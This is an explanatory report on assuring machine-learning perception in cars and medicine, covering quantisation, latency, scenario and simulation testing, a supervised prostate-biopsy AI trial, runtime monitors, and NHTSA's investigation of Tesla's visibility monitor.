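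The exceptions were severe. Wang and colleagues tested three approved kernels for one operation in the image classifier ConvNeXt. One had almost no effect, but the other two each cut accuracy by 52 points. The drop was the same at all three levels of precision, so ordinary rounding is an unlikely cause. Engineers could have found the problem only by running the whole model, not by testing the kernel alone.

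### What an average hides

Suppose a test set of 1,000 images includes 20 of stop signs partly covered by snow. The original detector is right on 950 images, including 16 of the snowy ones. The quantised detector is right on only 6 of the snowy ones, but it is right on ten more of the easy images, so its total is also 950. Overall accuracy is still 95%, but accuracy on snowy signs has fallen from 80% to 30%.

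Real losses may well concentrate in such cases. When a substitution changed at most 1% of a model's answers, Wang and colleagues found that 95.5% of the changes were on close calls, where the model gave its two best answers nearly equal probabilities. Close calls made up only 11% of the images and questions. For a pedestrian detector, they are likely to be the distant, poorly lit or half-hidden pedestrians. When a substitution changed more than 10% of the answers, however, most of the confident answers changed too, so high confidence does not protect against a badly faulty kernel.

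Quantisation can improve one score while making another worse. Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, quantised a ship detector meant for satellites. Its precision, the share of detections that are real ships, rose from 85.4% to 86.4%, but the number of missed ships rose from 267 to 394. Most ships received lower confidence scores, so more fell below the detector's threshold of 0.30. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 reduced the share of missed ships from 24% to 17%, close to the original 16%, but caused more false alarms. Engineers should therefore reconsider every threshold after quantisation, including those in any monitor that relies on the model's confidence.

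A better test runs the original and the deployed version on the same inputs and compares them case by case. The most important number is the count of *negative flips*, which are cases that the original gets right and the deployed version gets wrong. Engineers should count these separately for each group that matters to safety, such as children, cyclists or signs in fog. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) scores pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately at three levels of precision, but it uses a desktop graphics card and leaves automotive hardware for later work. The comparison by group is right, but engineers need to repeat it on the car's computer.

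Even small groups, such as snowy signs, need enough test images. If none of 60 independent images flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. Engineers should also decide beforehand how many flips they will accept, because they may be tempted to accept any result once they have seen it. Setting a limit in advance seems to be rare. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 sources and found none that had set a numerical margin in advance or released matching answer-by-answer results. Those sources concerned language models, but a car manufacturer could easily make the same omission.

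Disagreements between the quantised and original models also help identify difficult images. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), the image classifier ResNet-50 was right only 30% of the time on images where the two models' outputs diverged substantially, compared with 71% on the rest. The original model may have made many of the same errors, so quantisation did not necessarily cause them, but a person should still review these images first.

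### A correct answer that arrives late

A detector has failed if it recognises a stop sign only after the car has passed it, however accurate its bounding box. Even a short delay adds to the error in the sign's position relative to the car. At 60 mph, a car travels 26.8 metres per second, so it covers the permitted error of 1.2 metres in about 45 milliseconds. If the detection is older than that, the error exceeds the limit. The car's software can correct for the car's movement, but only if it has the time at which the camera took the picture.

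Latency is the time from an input to the matching output, which includes much more than running the network. In Goudemant and colleagues' tests, the computer processed image tiles in batches of six, and each batch took 103 milliseconds. Preparing the images and running the network each took half of that time. Dividing by six gives 17 milliseconds per tile, which is a fair measure of throughput, but no tile's result was ready until the whole batch had finished. This delay hardly matters for a satellite, but for a car the relevant figure would be 103 milliseconds plus the time to get the image from the camera. Hawkins and colleagues warn that fetching sensor data over an external network may delay the output unacceptably.

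One late answer at the wrong moment can cause a crash, so engineers use the worst-case execution time, the longest that a program can take on given hardware, rather than relying on average latency. In a vehicle's control loop, Hawkins and colleagues want this time to stay within its limit in every scenario. The worst case is difficult to establish on modern processors. When *BarkNet-Lite* ran on four processor threads of a phone, the standard deviation of its run times was between 61% and 121% of the mean, probably because the phone's cores run at different speeds. With one or two threads, it was under 4%.

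The detector may also run slower in operation than in any test, because another program may be using the processor or the computer may slow down to avoid overheating. Engineers can reserve processor cores for the detector, measure its run time under full load at the highest permitted temperature, and allow a margin above the slowest time measured. They should also have the system treat a late result as a missing one.

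### When the device cannot run the model

Sometimes the model will not run at all. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) found that 48% of the faults it catalogued arose during conversion, most often because the target software did not support an operation. Some tools work around this by moving the operation to the main processor. *Transformer Redesign for Late Fusion of Audio-Text Features on Ultra-Low-Power Edge Hardware* (2025) reports that this slows the model and risks a runtime failure on one small Google accelerator.

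When an operation fails on the deployed hardware, the easiest solution is to replace it with an equivalent one. *Input-Adaptive Gating of a Dehazing Front-End for On-Device Perception in Smoke-Obscured Environments* (2026) describes a network that crashed on a Raspberry Pi. The developers rebuilt one resizing step, confirmed that the old and new networks gave identical outputs at full precision, and scored the exported version again. The new export scored 0.741, against 0.740 for the first.

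If the model runs but is too slow, engineers first need to find out why, because quantisation or more processor cores may not help. In Shin's tests, quantisation made a classifier about twice as fast on a Jetson, a small computer common in robotics, but 1.76 times slower on a desktop processor that lacked the right instruction. On one accelerator, adding cores more than doubled a classifier's speed but did not speed up a detector, because the time went into moving the detector's much larger output off the chip.

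The remaining options take more work. Developers can retrain the model with quantisation simulated during training, or train a smaller one, but either way the new model must go back through Stages 4 and 5. Using a faster computer avoids changing the model but requires separate platform validation. The manufacturer can also lower the car's top speed, which gives the detector more time and shortens the distance at which it must work, but engineers must then return to the system safety requirements and derive the detector's requirements again.

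## How is the integrated system tested before it is relied on?

Once the detector runs correctly on the car's own computer, engineers test it as part of the whole car. They have to decide which situations to test, what counts as a pass, and how far to trust simulator results.

### From hazards to scenarios

Engineers write an operational scenario by taking a hazard and adding conditions from the operating domain that could cause it. If the hazard is that the car fails to detect a stop sign and doesn't stop, the conditions include glare, rain, speed and anything that hides the sign. The opposite hazard, that the car brakes for a sign that does not apply to it, needs its own scenarios, such as a stop sign that faces a side road or one painted on the back of a van.

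A scenario for the first hazard could look like this (the numbers are invented):

- Situation: The car approaches a junction at 50 mph (22.4 metres per second) on a wet road, with the sun low behind the sign. A parked van hides the sign until the car is 70 metres from the stop line. Another car follows two seconds behind. The map has no record of the sign, and the driver does nothing.
- Pass criterion: In each of 20 runs, the car stops before the line without braking harder than 5 metres per second squared.

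Braking at that rate takes 22.4² / (2 × 5) ≈ 50 metres. This leaves 20 metres, or about 0.9 seconds, for the detector to find the sign, the software to combine enough frames and the brakes to respond. The limit on braking protects the people in the car behind. The scenario leaves out the map and the driver's help so that neither can compensate for a failing detector, and engineers would run it again with both.

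Repeated runs matter because the same scenario can end differently each time. A car that failed half the time would still succeed on three runs in a row one time in eight.

The criterion also has to describe the outcome that matters. SMIRK's two collisions counted as passes because the car had begun to brake.

### Choosing 25 scenarios out of 2,430

Even a small operating domain like SMIRK's has many combinations of conditions. Borg and colleagues varied the pedestrian's starting position (3 options), distance (3), appearance (6), speed (3) and direction (5), as well as the car's speed (3), which gives 2,430 combinations. They reduced these to 25 scenarios with pairwise testing, which looks for a small set of scenarios where every pair of values from different conditions occurs at least once. The method assumes that most faults need no more than two particular conditions to appear. They also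 used it to reduce 324 combinations of moving spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, for which the car should not brake, to 13 scenarios.

The 25 scenarios do not quite achieve this coverage. Six appearances and five directions alone make 30 pairs, and nine of these are missing from the published list. Only one scenario has a pedestrian coming straight towards the car, while a complete set would have at least six, one for each appearance. That scenario ended in one of the two collisions.

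Engineers can justify calling a set of scenarios sufficient by showing that every hazard and every condition in the operating domain appears in at least one scenario, and by explaining why they left out the remaining combinations. They can add scenarios based on the model's known errors. Borg and colleagues repeated every scenario with its numbers randomly changed by up to 10%, and they suggest using search algorithms to look for collisions.

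Even good coverage does not show how often the car will fail on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that scenarios chosen to expose failures do not show how often those situations arise. Tests that share the same modelling errors also do not provide independent evidence. A scenario set can therefore support the claim that the car copes with the hazards its engineers know about, but a claim about the accident rate needs other evidence.

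### What the SMIRK tests left unproved

Before SMIRK brakes, the radar must predict a collision, the camera model must find a pedestrian, and the network that rejects unfamiliar images must accept the camera image. Simple rules then check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If the result passes, the car brakes as hard as it can.

All the tests took place in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. The car braked for every pedestrian and for none of the 13 objects. It also passed the randomly altered versions of the scenarios. The tests were fairly easy, though, because in 14 of the 25 pedestrian scenarios the car started at less than 10 metres per second (22 mph), about half the maximum speed in the operating domain.

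Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this evidence. The training images came from the same simulator as the tests, and hardly anything in those images varied except the clouds. One of the six pedestrian figures in the scenarios had also appeared in the training data. All pedestrians shared one radar signature and all objects shared a simple spherical one, so more realistic signatures might have changed the results. Some of the team had also found in earlier work that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in two simulators.

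SMIRK was also the only assistance system in its car, whereas a real car has several that share sensors and brakes. The developers expect deployment to be one of the two AMLAS stages that would change most for a real vehicle, and they warn that nobody should ever install SMIRK in one.

### Replacing simulated parts with real ones

Engineers usually start with simulation because it is cheap and safe. In *software-in-the-loop* testing, the driving software controls a simulated car in a simulated world. The software's actions affect its next inputs, so engineers can check whether the car recovers from a missed frame. They can also run thousands of scenarios too dangerous or too rare to stage. They will not find faults in anything the simulator leaves out, such as dirt on the lens or a worn brake.

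In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, the car's actual computer processes the simulated images. This works well for finding overloaded processors, late results and faulty connections between components. It does not test the camera if the simulator feeds images straight into the computer. It may not test timing either, since Lambertenghi and colleagues found a hardware-in-the-loop study that ran without real-time constraints. They recommend describing separately how each part of a test works, from the road and other road users to the sensors and brakes, because readers cannot tell from a method's name which parts are real.

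The next step is *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, in which a real car drives around an empty site while its software responds to a simulated scene. Engineers can measure real steering and braking without risking a collision. In *mixed-reality* testing, they insert virtual obstacles into the real camera images, which also tests how the software handles real light and sensor noise.

On a test track, the obstacles are also real, except that dummies stand in for pedestrians. Track tests can expose errors in the simulator, but each run takes time, and the testers choose the conditions. Kidd and Spivey's tests with reflective strips showed that a car can do well with the standard dummy but fail when the dummy's clothing is changed.

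### When simulation and reality disagree

A simulator can miss failures that happen in reality, which gives engineers false confidence, or produce failures that never happen in reality, which wastes their time. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) found both kinds of error in one experiment, reported in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*.

Researchers drove a small model car around indoor tracks and ran the same courses in simulation. One driving system steered from camera images using a neural network trained on real images. The other detected obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. On an easy course, both systems succeeded every time under every method. The table gives the number of failed runs on a harder course and in an unfamiliar room. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

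| Course and system | Real car | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder course, camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder course, depth sensor | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, depth sensor | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

The system in the second row failed half its real runs, but an engineer who relied on simulation would have approved it. The researchers traced these failures to perception. When they gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs. Errors in the simulated car's movements mattered less, although its left-turn radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres.

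The vehicle-in-the-loop result in that row is only a partial improvement, because the car failed at a different obstacle from the one that caused trouble in the real runs. Engineers trying to fix the fault might have looked in the wrong place.

These failure rates do not carry over to full-size cars. The tracks were indoors, there were at most eight runs per method, and the software ran on a separate workstation rather than on the car. The depth-sensor system also grouped points by a fixed rule instead of using a trained model. But the experiment shows that engineers cannot assume a simulator's results are conservative, since it made the camera system look worse than it was on one course and better than it was in another room.

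### Evidence that a simulator is good enough

To support G6.5, the 2021 AMLAS claim about simulation, engineers need evidence that the simulator is suitable for their particular use. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) thought a simulator adequate for testing planning or control might be unsuitable for testing perception, because lighting, shadows and sensor effects are hard to reproduce. A simulator might therefore predict the car's braking distance well and still be useless for testing the stop-sign detector in low sun.

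A simulator setting needs checking even when it is labelled in physical units. The detector has to meet its threshold across specified ranges of rain, and a simulator may let engineers choose the rainfall in millimetres per hour. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that this number is not enough, and that engineers should also check that the simulated rain resembles real rain and affects the perception system in the same way.

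The most direct evidence comes from running the same scenarios in simulation and in reality and comparing which ones pass. The dangerous cases are those that pass in simulation but fail on the track, so engineers should count them separately from those that fail only in simulation. When the margin is narrow, a small error in the simulation can change the result. In the stop-sign scenario above, if the simulated brakes respond 0.2 seconds too early, the real car will travel 4.5 metres further than the simulated one before stopping. But more realistic images may make no difference to what the car does.

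Researchers seldom check the whole chain from sensor data to safety outcomes when they compare simulation with reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies that tried to measure or reduce the gap between the two, and 94% reported some form of measurement or validation. But only 61 used more than one of four kinds of measure (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and only three used all four.

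An imperfect simulator can still be useful if engineers measure how well it predicts reality. *Sim2Val* (2025) recreated events from a self-driving system's road tests, such as junctions and bends, in simulation. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the simulated car drive for eight more. Measures such as the simulated car's distance from the centre of the lane correlated strongly with those from the real car.

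Engineers can use paired real and simulated results to improve an estimate of real performance. They run many more events in simulation only, then adjust the real average if the paired events were easier or harder than the rest. With enough simulated events, the variance of the estimate can fall to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the variance, as much as doubling the number of real drives would. But a correlation measured on ordinary junctions may not hold when a van hides a sign.

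Official test programmes make similarly limited claims. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, checks simulation models against physical tests in its virtual-testing protocol. But the protocol allows idealised perception, so Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that it does not establish how robust a car's perception is. They also note that engineers may need new comparisons after retraining the driving system, replacing a sensor model or modifying the vehicle.

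### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the stop-sign detector would run on public roads while a person or an older system drives. Engineers would compare its output with the driver's actions, the map or labels that people add later. This tests the detector with real cameras, weather and the mix of signs found on the road, and the detector cannot cause an accident because it controls nothing. Shadow deployment is a good way to find problems that nobody thought to put in a scenario, such as an unusual local sign or a reflection on the windscreen.

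Because the detector does not control the car, engineers also cannot see the consequences of its errors. If it reports a nonexistent stop sign during the shadow deployment, the car drives on. In normal use, the car would brake, the next images would come from a slower car, and the driver behind would have to react. Practitioners quoted in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) make the same complaint about other tests without feedback, in which "it is hard to measure the perception error on downstream modules".

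Comparing the detector with the driver also fails to reveal mistakes that both make. If both miss a stop sign, the record shows no disagreement. Engineers therefore need to label a random sample of journeys as well as review the disagreements.

The lack of feedback in a shadow deployment matters less for a diagnostic classifier, because examining a biopsy does not change it. But a shadow deployment cannot show how seeing the software's output might affect a doctor's judgement.

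### A supervised trial in three hospitals

In a supervised trial, the component's outputs affect real decisions, but a qualified person can overrule them. For the car, this person would be a trained safety driver. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial in medicine. The study, Articulate Pro, introduced the commercial system Paige Prostate at NHS hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol.

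Paige Prostate analyses digital images of biopsy slides, marks each slide as suspicious or not, and suggests a grade for any cancer. Pathologists use five Grade Groups, from 1 (least aggressive) to 5 (most aggressive), and doctors consider the group when choosing between treatment and monitoring.

The study covered 1,613 cases in four phases:

1. Pathologists reported 564 cases without AI, as a baseline.
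2. They tried the system on 48 cases to get used to it.
3. In 397 cases, they completed and locked their own report before they saw the AI's output. If the two differed on whether there was cancer, or differed enough on its grade, the pathologist ordered extra staining or asked a colleague.
4. In the last 604 cases, they could look at the AI's output from the start.

The third phase is the most informative about safety, because the pathologist's original opinion is on record. Its results cover 386 cases from two hospitals. The third hospital stopped after 11 cases because the extra data entry took too long.

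The final report differed from the locked one in 21 of the 386 cases (5.4%). In 19 of them, only the grade changed. In the other two, the pathologist had intended to report benign tissue, but the final report recorded a small cancer in one case and a suspicious but inconclusive finding in the other. Specialists at the hospitals judged that five of the 21 changes (1.3% of all cases) could have affected the patient's care.

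In 10 of the 19 grade changes, the final grade matched neither the pathologist's first grade nor the AI's, so the AI can't simply be credited with correcting 21 mistakes. The disagreement had prompted another look. A routine second opinion might have led to some of the same changes without any AI, but the study had no comparison group to test this.

Knowing that the AI would check the case may also have affected the first opinion. The pathologist who called the small cancer benign had noticed the spot and considered extra staining, but expected the AI to flag it.

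### What the trial shows about safety

The AI also made errors. In the third phase, it found nothing suspicious in 54 cases, but the final diagnosis was cancer in two of these and inconclusive but suspicious in nine. The locked reports limited the danger because pathologists had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's negative result.

The fourth phase, which is closer to how hospitals would normally use the system, lacked that protection. The AI's negative results appeared more reliable there, but the researchers judged them against the final report, which the pathologist wrote with access to the AI's output. If the AI missed a cancer and the pathologist trusted it, the case would have counted as a correct negative. This is a realistic concern because pathologists ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the AI's most useful function, and all eight who answered the final survey agreed that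 it did not generally miss suspicious areas. Browning and colleagues advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue themselves.

The saving in laboratory work is hard to interpret for the same reason. After adjustment for the mix of diagnoses, pathologists ordered extra staining in significantly fewer cases at all three hospitals. At one, the share fell from 38.9% to 24.1%. This is a pure gain if the AI made pathologists more certain and they were right to be, but some of the stains they didn't order might have revealed a cancer. The researchers did not follow the patients for long enough to find out.

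The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* announced the results in July 2026. The evidence for its title is reasonable if "safely" means that trained specialists used the system in over 1,000 cases without obviously disrupting diagnosis. The mix of diagnoses and grades did not differ significantly between the first and last phases, but the phases involved different patients at different times, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two ways of working are equally safe. The researchers did not systematically record technical failures, although they reported that 14 cases were excluded because of problems with the AI platform.

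The number of cases also limits the conclusions, because the researchers chose it for feasibility rather than to detect a particular rate of harm. With five changes in 386 cases, the true share of patients whose care might change could be from about 0.4% to 3%.

Rare harm is even harder to rule out. Suppose that relying on the AI caused pathologists to miss a cancer in one case out of 1,000. The chance of seeing no such error in the fourth phase's 604 cases would be 0.999⁶⁰⁴, or about 55%. Yet the UK does 70,000 to 100,000 prostate biopsies a year, so the same rate would mean 70 to 100 missed cancers.

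All the pathologists in the trial were specialists in urological disease, whereas non-specialists diagnose most prostate biopsies in the UK. Browning and colleagues expect the AI to help non-specialists more, but non-specialists may also be less likely to notice when it is wrong. A study of this risk would need many more cases and an independent expert diagnosis for each. Browning and colleagues left out independent diagnoses because obtaining them would have delayed patients' reports.

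## How do development assumptions become checks made in operation?

Tests before release show that a system was safe enough under certain conditions, and engineers then need to know whether those conditions still hold on the road. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) propose that engineers go through the finished safety case, find every condition whose change would invalidate the argument, and build a monitor for each. Engineers specify the data each monitor uses, the sensors that supply it and the reading that triggers a response. They also record why they created the monitor, because someone investigating an alarm five years later will need to know.

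### Reading a safety case for what could change

Picardi and colleagues derive monitors from four kinds of item in the argument: context, assumptions, evidence and justifications.

Context is the easiest part of a safety case to turn into a check made in operation. One example is a speech recogniser whose safety case defines the training data as adult voices. Engineers need a monitor that recognises when a speaker is not an adult, because nobody has shown that the model is safe for children. For the stop-sign detector, the equivalent context is the list of countries whose signs appear in the training data.

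Evidence takes more thought because a test result looks like a plain fact, so engineers have to ask how they obtained it. If every verification image came from a camera 1.4 metres above the road, the result depends on that height, even if no one recorded it as an assumption. Justifications can also fail. For example, J6.2 in the 2021 argument is that engineers identified the model's errors sufficiently well, and every error that occurs in service but is missing from the log is evidence against that justification.

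Other assumptions are hidden in calculations. For example, the limit of one missed sign in 200 assumes 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles. If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a city with 600 stop signs per 1,000 miles, a car that misses one sign in 200 will miss three per 1,000 miles instead of the permitted one, even though the detector performs as well as before.

That last assumption is about exposure, meaning how often a situation arises. The others are about the environment (weather, signs, people), the surrounding system (the car's speed and brakes) or the platform (the camera, computer and software that run the model). The table gives six assumptions for the stop-sign car, with invented thresholds.

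| Assumption | Kind | Quantity | Threshold | Sensor or source | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog is no thicker than in verification | Environment | Visibility | Below 180 metres | Fog sensor on the car | Slow down and ask the driver to take over |
| Signs look like those in the training data | Environment | Country | Any country not on the list | Satellite positioning | Switch off automatic stopping and tell the driver |
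| The car can stop within 80 metres | Surrounding system | Speed | Above 60 mph, or less on a wet road | Wheel-speed and rain sensors | Limit the speed |
| The camera points where it did in testing | Platform | Camera angle | More than 1 degree off | Software that tracks lane markings | Switch off automatic stopping until a garage realigns the camera |
| The computer runs the validated software | Platform | Version of the model and libraries | Any mismatch | Check at start-up | Do not start the detector |
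| The car passes about 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles | Exposure | Signs passed per 1,000 miles | Above 300 | Maps and journey records from all cars | Engineers recalculate the permitted miss rate |

The threshold of 300 signs makes sense only if the car misses fewer signs than the requirement allows. If tests showed that it misses one sign in 400, it would reach its limit at 400 signs per 1,000 miles, and an alarm at 300 would give engineers time to act. This is the only row that requires no action from the car, because one extra stop sign is not an emergency. A few months of extra signs, however, may be a reason to change the requirement.

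Each additional monitor makes false alarms more likely. If a car has 20 independent monitors and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any journey, about 18% of journeys will include at least one. Drivers will soon ignore the alarms or switch the function off. Engineers should therefore prioritize the assumptions whose failure would most damage the argument, and check the rest less often or in the workshop.

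### When a situation becomes more common

Picardi and colleagues give an example of exposure in which engineers accept a classifier because of both the harm that a mistake would cause and how rarely the system meets the object in question. Its accuracy is 0.87, and the system meets the object once in 10 hours. If the chance of an error at each encounter is 0.13, the error rate is

0.13 × 0.1 = 0.013 errors per hour, or about one in 77 hours

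If encounters triple, it becomes

0.13 × 0.3 = 0.039 errors per hour, or about one in 26 hours

The model has not changed, so engineers who repeated the verification tests would get 0.87 again. They can find this problem only by monitoring the number of encounters.

Picardi and colleagues suggest counting how often the model predicts the class and raising an alarm if the frequency shifts. The count takes time to become informative. Suppose engineers expect 10 encounters in 100 hours and set the alarm at 20. If encounters are independent, the alarm will go off by mistake in about 0.4% of such periods and will detect a tripling of the rate in about 98%. But over those 100 hours, the model will make about four errors on average. A hundred cars that each drive for an hour a day can collect the same amount of data in one day, though averaging over all of them may hide a large change in one town.

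A more serious difficulty is that the count comes from the model whose errors are in question. Suppose encounters triple from 0.1 to 0.3 per hour while accuracy falls from 0.87 to 0.29, perhaps because the new objects look different. The model recognises 0.087 objects per hour both before the change (0.87 × 0.1) and after it (0.29 × 0.3), so the count stays the same while errors rise to one in about five hours. Engineers should count encounters from an independent source if they can. A map will do for stop signs, but for pedestrians they may need a second kind of sensor, or people to label a sample of the images.

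### Measuring fog and light

Where engineers know a physical cause of errors, they can measure it directly. Picardi and colleagues describe a road-sign classifier whose developers have measured how its performance changes as fog thickens. The car can then use a simple moisture sensor to estimate the classifier's accuracy and detect when conditions are outside its safe range. This avoids having to detect a shift in inputs as complex as images or check outputs without ground truth, both of which Picardi and colleagues identify as difficulties in monitoring machine learning in operation.

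The threshold should be stricter than the level at which verification failed. Suppose the detector met its requirement at a visibility of 150 metres and failed at 120. If the fog sensor can read up to 20% too high, a reading of 180 metres may mean a true visibility of only 150, so the alarm has to go off at 180.

The driver also needs time to respond. If taking over requires five seconds, a car at 60 mph travels 134 metres before the driver has control. A sensor on the car measures only the air around it, so the car may already be deep in a fog bank when the alarm sounds. Engineers can reduce this risk by slowing the car at a much earlier threshold, such as 300 metres, or by using weather reports and warnings from vehicles ahead.

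Engineers can easily measure the wrong thing. A moisture sensor would not detect smoke or dust, which can also blind a camera. A light meter would suit the daytime pedestrian detector in Hawkins and colleagues' example, but it would not protect against low sun, which dazzles the camera when there is plenty of light. If software added the fog to the verification images, engineers also have to match its density to sensor readings on a real road, as they do with simulated rain.

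Two conditions, such as light fog and dusk, may each be within the tested range even though their combination is not. Picardi and colleagues list this among their open challenges because the number of combinations grows quickly and the ones that matter are hard to find. Engineers can partly solve the problem by setting limits on pairs of conditions they have tested together, for example by requiring better visibility at dusk than at noon.

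### Emergency stops and other early signs

A leading indicator is an event that tends to happen before accidents. Picardi and colleagues give the examples of emergency stops and disengagements, in which the car hands control to the driver. If either becomes frequent, developers should look for the cause. These indicators are useful because nobody has to guess the cause beforehand. A scratched lens, an unfamiliar kind of road marking and a faulty brake sensor could all lead to more emergency stops.

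These counts are easy to misread. Emergency stops will increase if the manufacturer sells more cars in crowded cities, even if the detector works perfectly. Engineers therefore need to compare rates per mile driven with the function switched on, for similar roads and weather. The record will also seem to improve if the monitor that triggers disengagements stops working, because the car will hand over control less often.

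For the stop-sign hazard, a useful measure is the distance at which the detector first reports each sign. The car's software can calculate this distance once the car reaches the sign. If the typical distance falls from 110 metres to 90 over a winter, the detector still meets its 80-metre requirement, but its margin has shrunk from 30 metres to 10. Emergency stops are a poor indicator because a car does not brake for a sign it never detects. The distance measure also omits signs that the detector missed completely, so engineers still need the map to find them.

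### Tesla's monitor for poor visibility

US regulators are investigating a monitor of this kind in Tesla's cars. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is driver-assistance software that can steer, accelerate and brake while the driver supervises. It relies entirely on cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a *degradation detection system*, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

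The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By the time it closed this phase on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

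The late alerts show why a monitor needs a time limit as well as a threshold. A test that recorded only whether the monitor raised an alert would count one raised half a second before impact as a success.

Tesla was also slow to improve the monitor. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but the company began developing an update only on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report of the crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine incidents if the cars had already had it. NHTSA believes that Tesla may have under-reported such crashes for part of the period, because limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying them consistently.

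NHTSA opened a more detailed engineering analysis on the day it closed the first phase, in a document with the same title. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, both the original and updated versions of the monitor, and six more recent incidents that may be related. Sriram and Shepardson reported for Reuters that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall.

NHTSA then sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July. Several cover information that a monitoring strategy should already contain. NHTSA asks which kinds of poor visibility the system recognises, which it cannot, and what confidence value triggers each alert. It asks how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver receiving an alert. It also asks how far away FSD can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and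 glare. Engineers would need to know these distances to set any threshold.

NHTSA also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Even a monitor that detects fog perfectly gives little protection if the driver does not notice the warning. Another question is whether Tesla's changes to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility made the system miss more real problems.

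Part of the difficulty may be that the monitor has no independent source of information. If FSD has only cameras, its software presumably has to judge from the camera images whether those images are good enough. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras. Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing the camera signal, eliminates the degradation from glare. NHTSA has also asked for the tests behind this claim.

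Setting a threshold also requires a limit on the conditions in which the system should work. NHTSA asks Tesla to confirm or correct public statements including one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions". If engineers took that as the operating domain, they would have no level of fog at which to set an alarm.

The investigation has not established a defect, and nine crashes do not show that FSD is worse than human drivers, who also crash in fog. A fair comparison would need the number of miles FSD drives in poor visibility. The agency has asked for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, but not by weather or visibility, so the answer will not be enough to calculate FSD's crash rate in those conditions.

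Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including those about individual crashes, design changes and driver alerts. As of early December, the agency did not appear to have closed the investigation or sought a recall.

### Assumptions that nobody recorded

Engineers can't derive a monitor from an unwritten assumption, and unwritten assumptions may be the ones that cause accidents. The reflective strips in IIHS's tests are a plausible example, since few people would think to record that emergency braking depends on what pedestrians wear.

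One approach is to list the conditions that engineers have tested instead of the dangers they can imagine. The function then works only when the measured conditions match the list, and any mismatch counts as a violation. A function with SMIRK's operating domain would not run on a two-lane road, even if no one had identified a danger there. This is safer, but it makes the function available less often. It also protects only against differences that the car's sensors can measure, and they can't measure every property of a pedestrian's clothes.

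Engineers can also add monitors that do not depend on knowing the cause. These include leading indicators, statistical novelty detection, which looks for inputs unlike the development data, and comparisons between sensors. Picardi and colleagues describe a crop-monitoring drone whose camera has six channels, each with its own analysis. Development data might show that when channels 1, 3 and 4 agree on a result, channel 2 gives the same result 98% of the time. If that figure fell to 90% in service, engineers would know that something had changed but would still have to find out what. This check would miss a change that misled all the channels in the same way.

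The list of assumptions can also grow with experience. After IIHS's results, any manufacturer can add reflective clothing to its log and its tests. The harm from learning this way depends on where the first failure happens, so it makes sense to look for surprises on test tracks and in shadow deployments, and to share incident reports between companies.

None of these replies fully answers the objection, and a safety case should not treat a complete set of monitors as proof that engineers have thought of everything. But in the case under investigation, Tesla already knew that cameras can lose sight of the road and had built a monitor for it. The regulator is concerned that the monitor reacts too late or not at all. Engineers can test for that failure before release by driving towards low sun and through artificial fog on a track and measuring how many seconds of warning the driver gets.

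## Can a monitor recognise inputs unlike the development data?

A monitor can recognise some unfamiliar inputs. It is most reliable when they look nothing like the development data, but many unexpected inputs on a road differ less obviously. Sensors for light or fog cover only the conditions that engineers thought to measure. To look for other differences, engineers can compare the inputs themselves with the development data.

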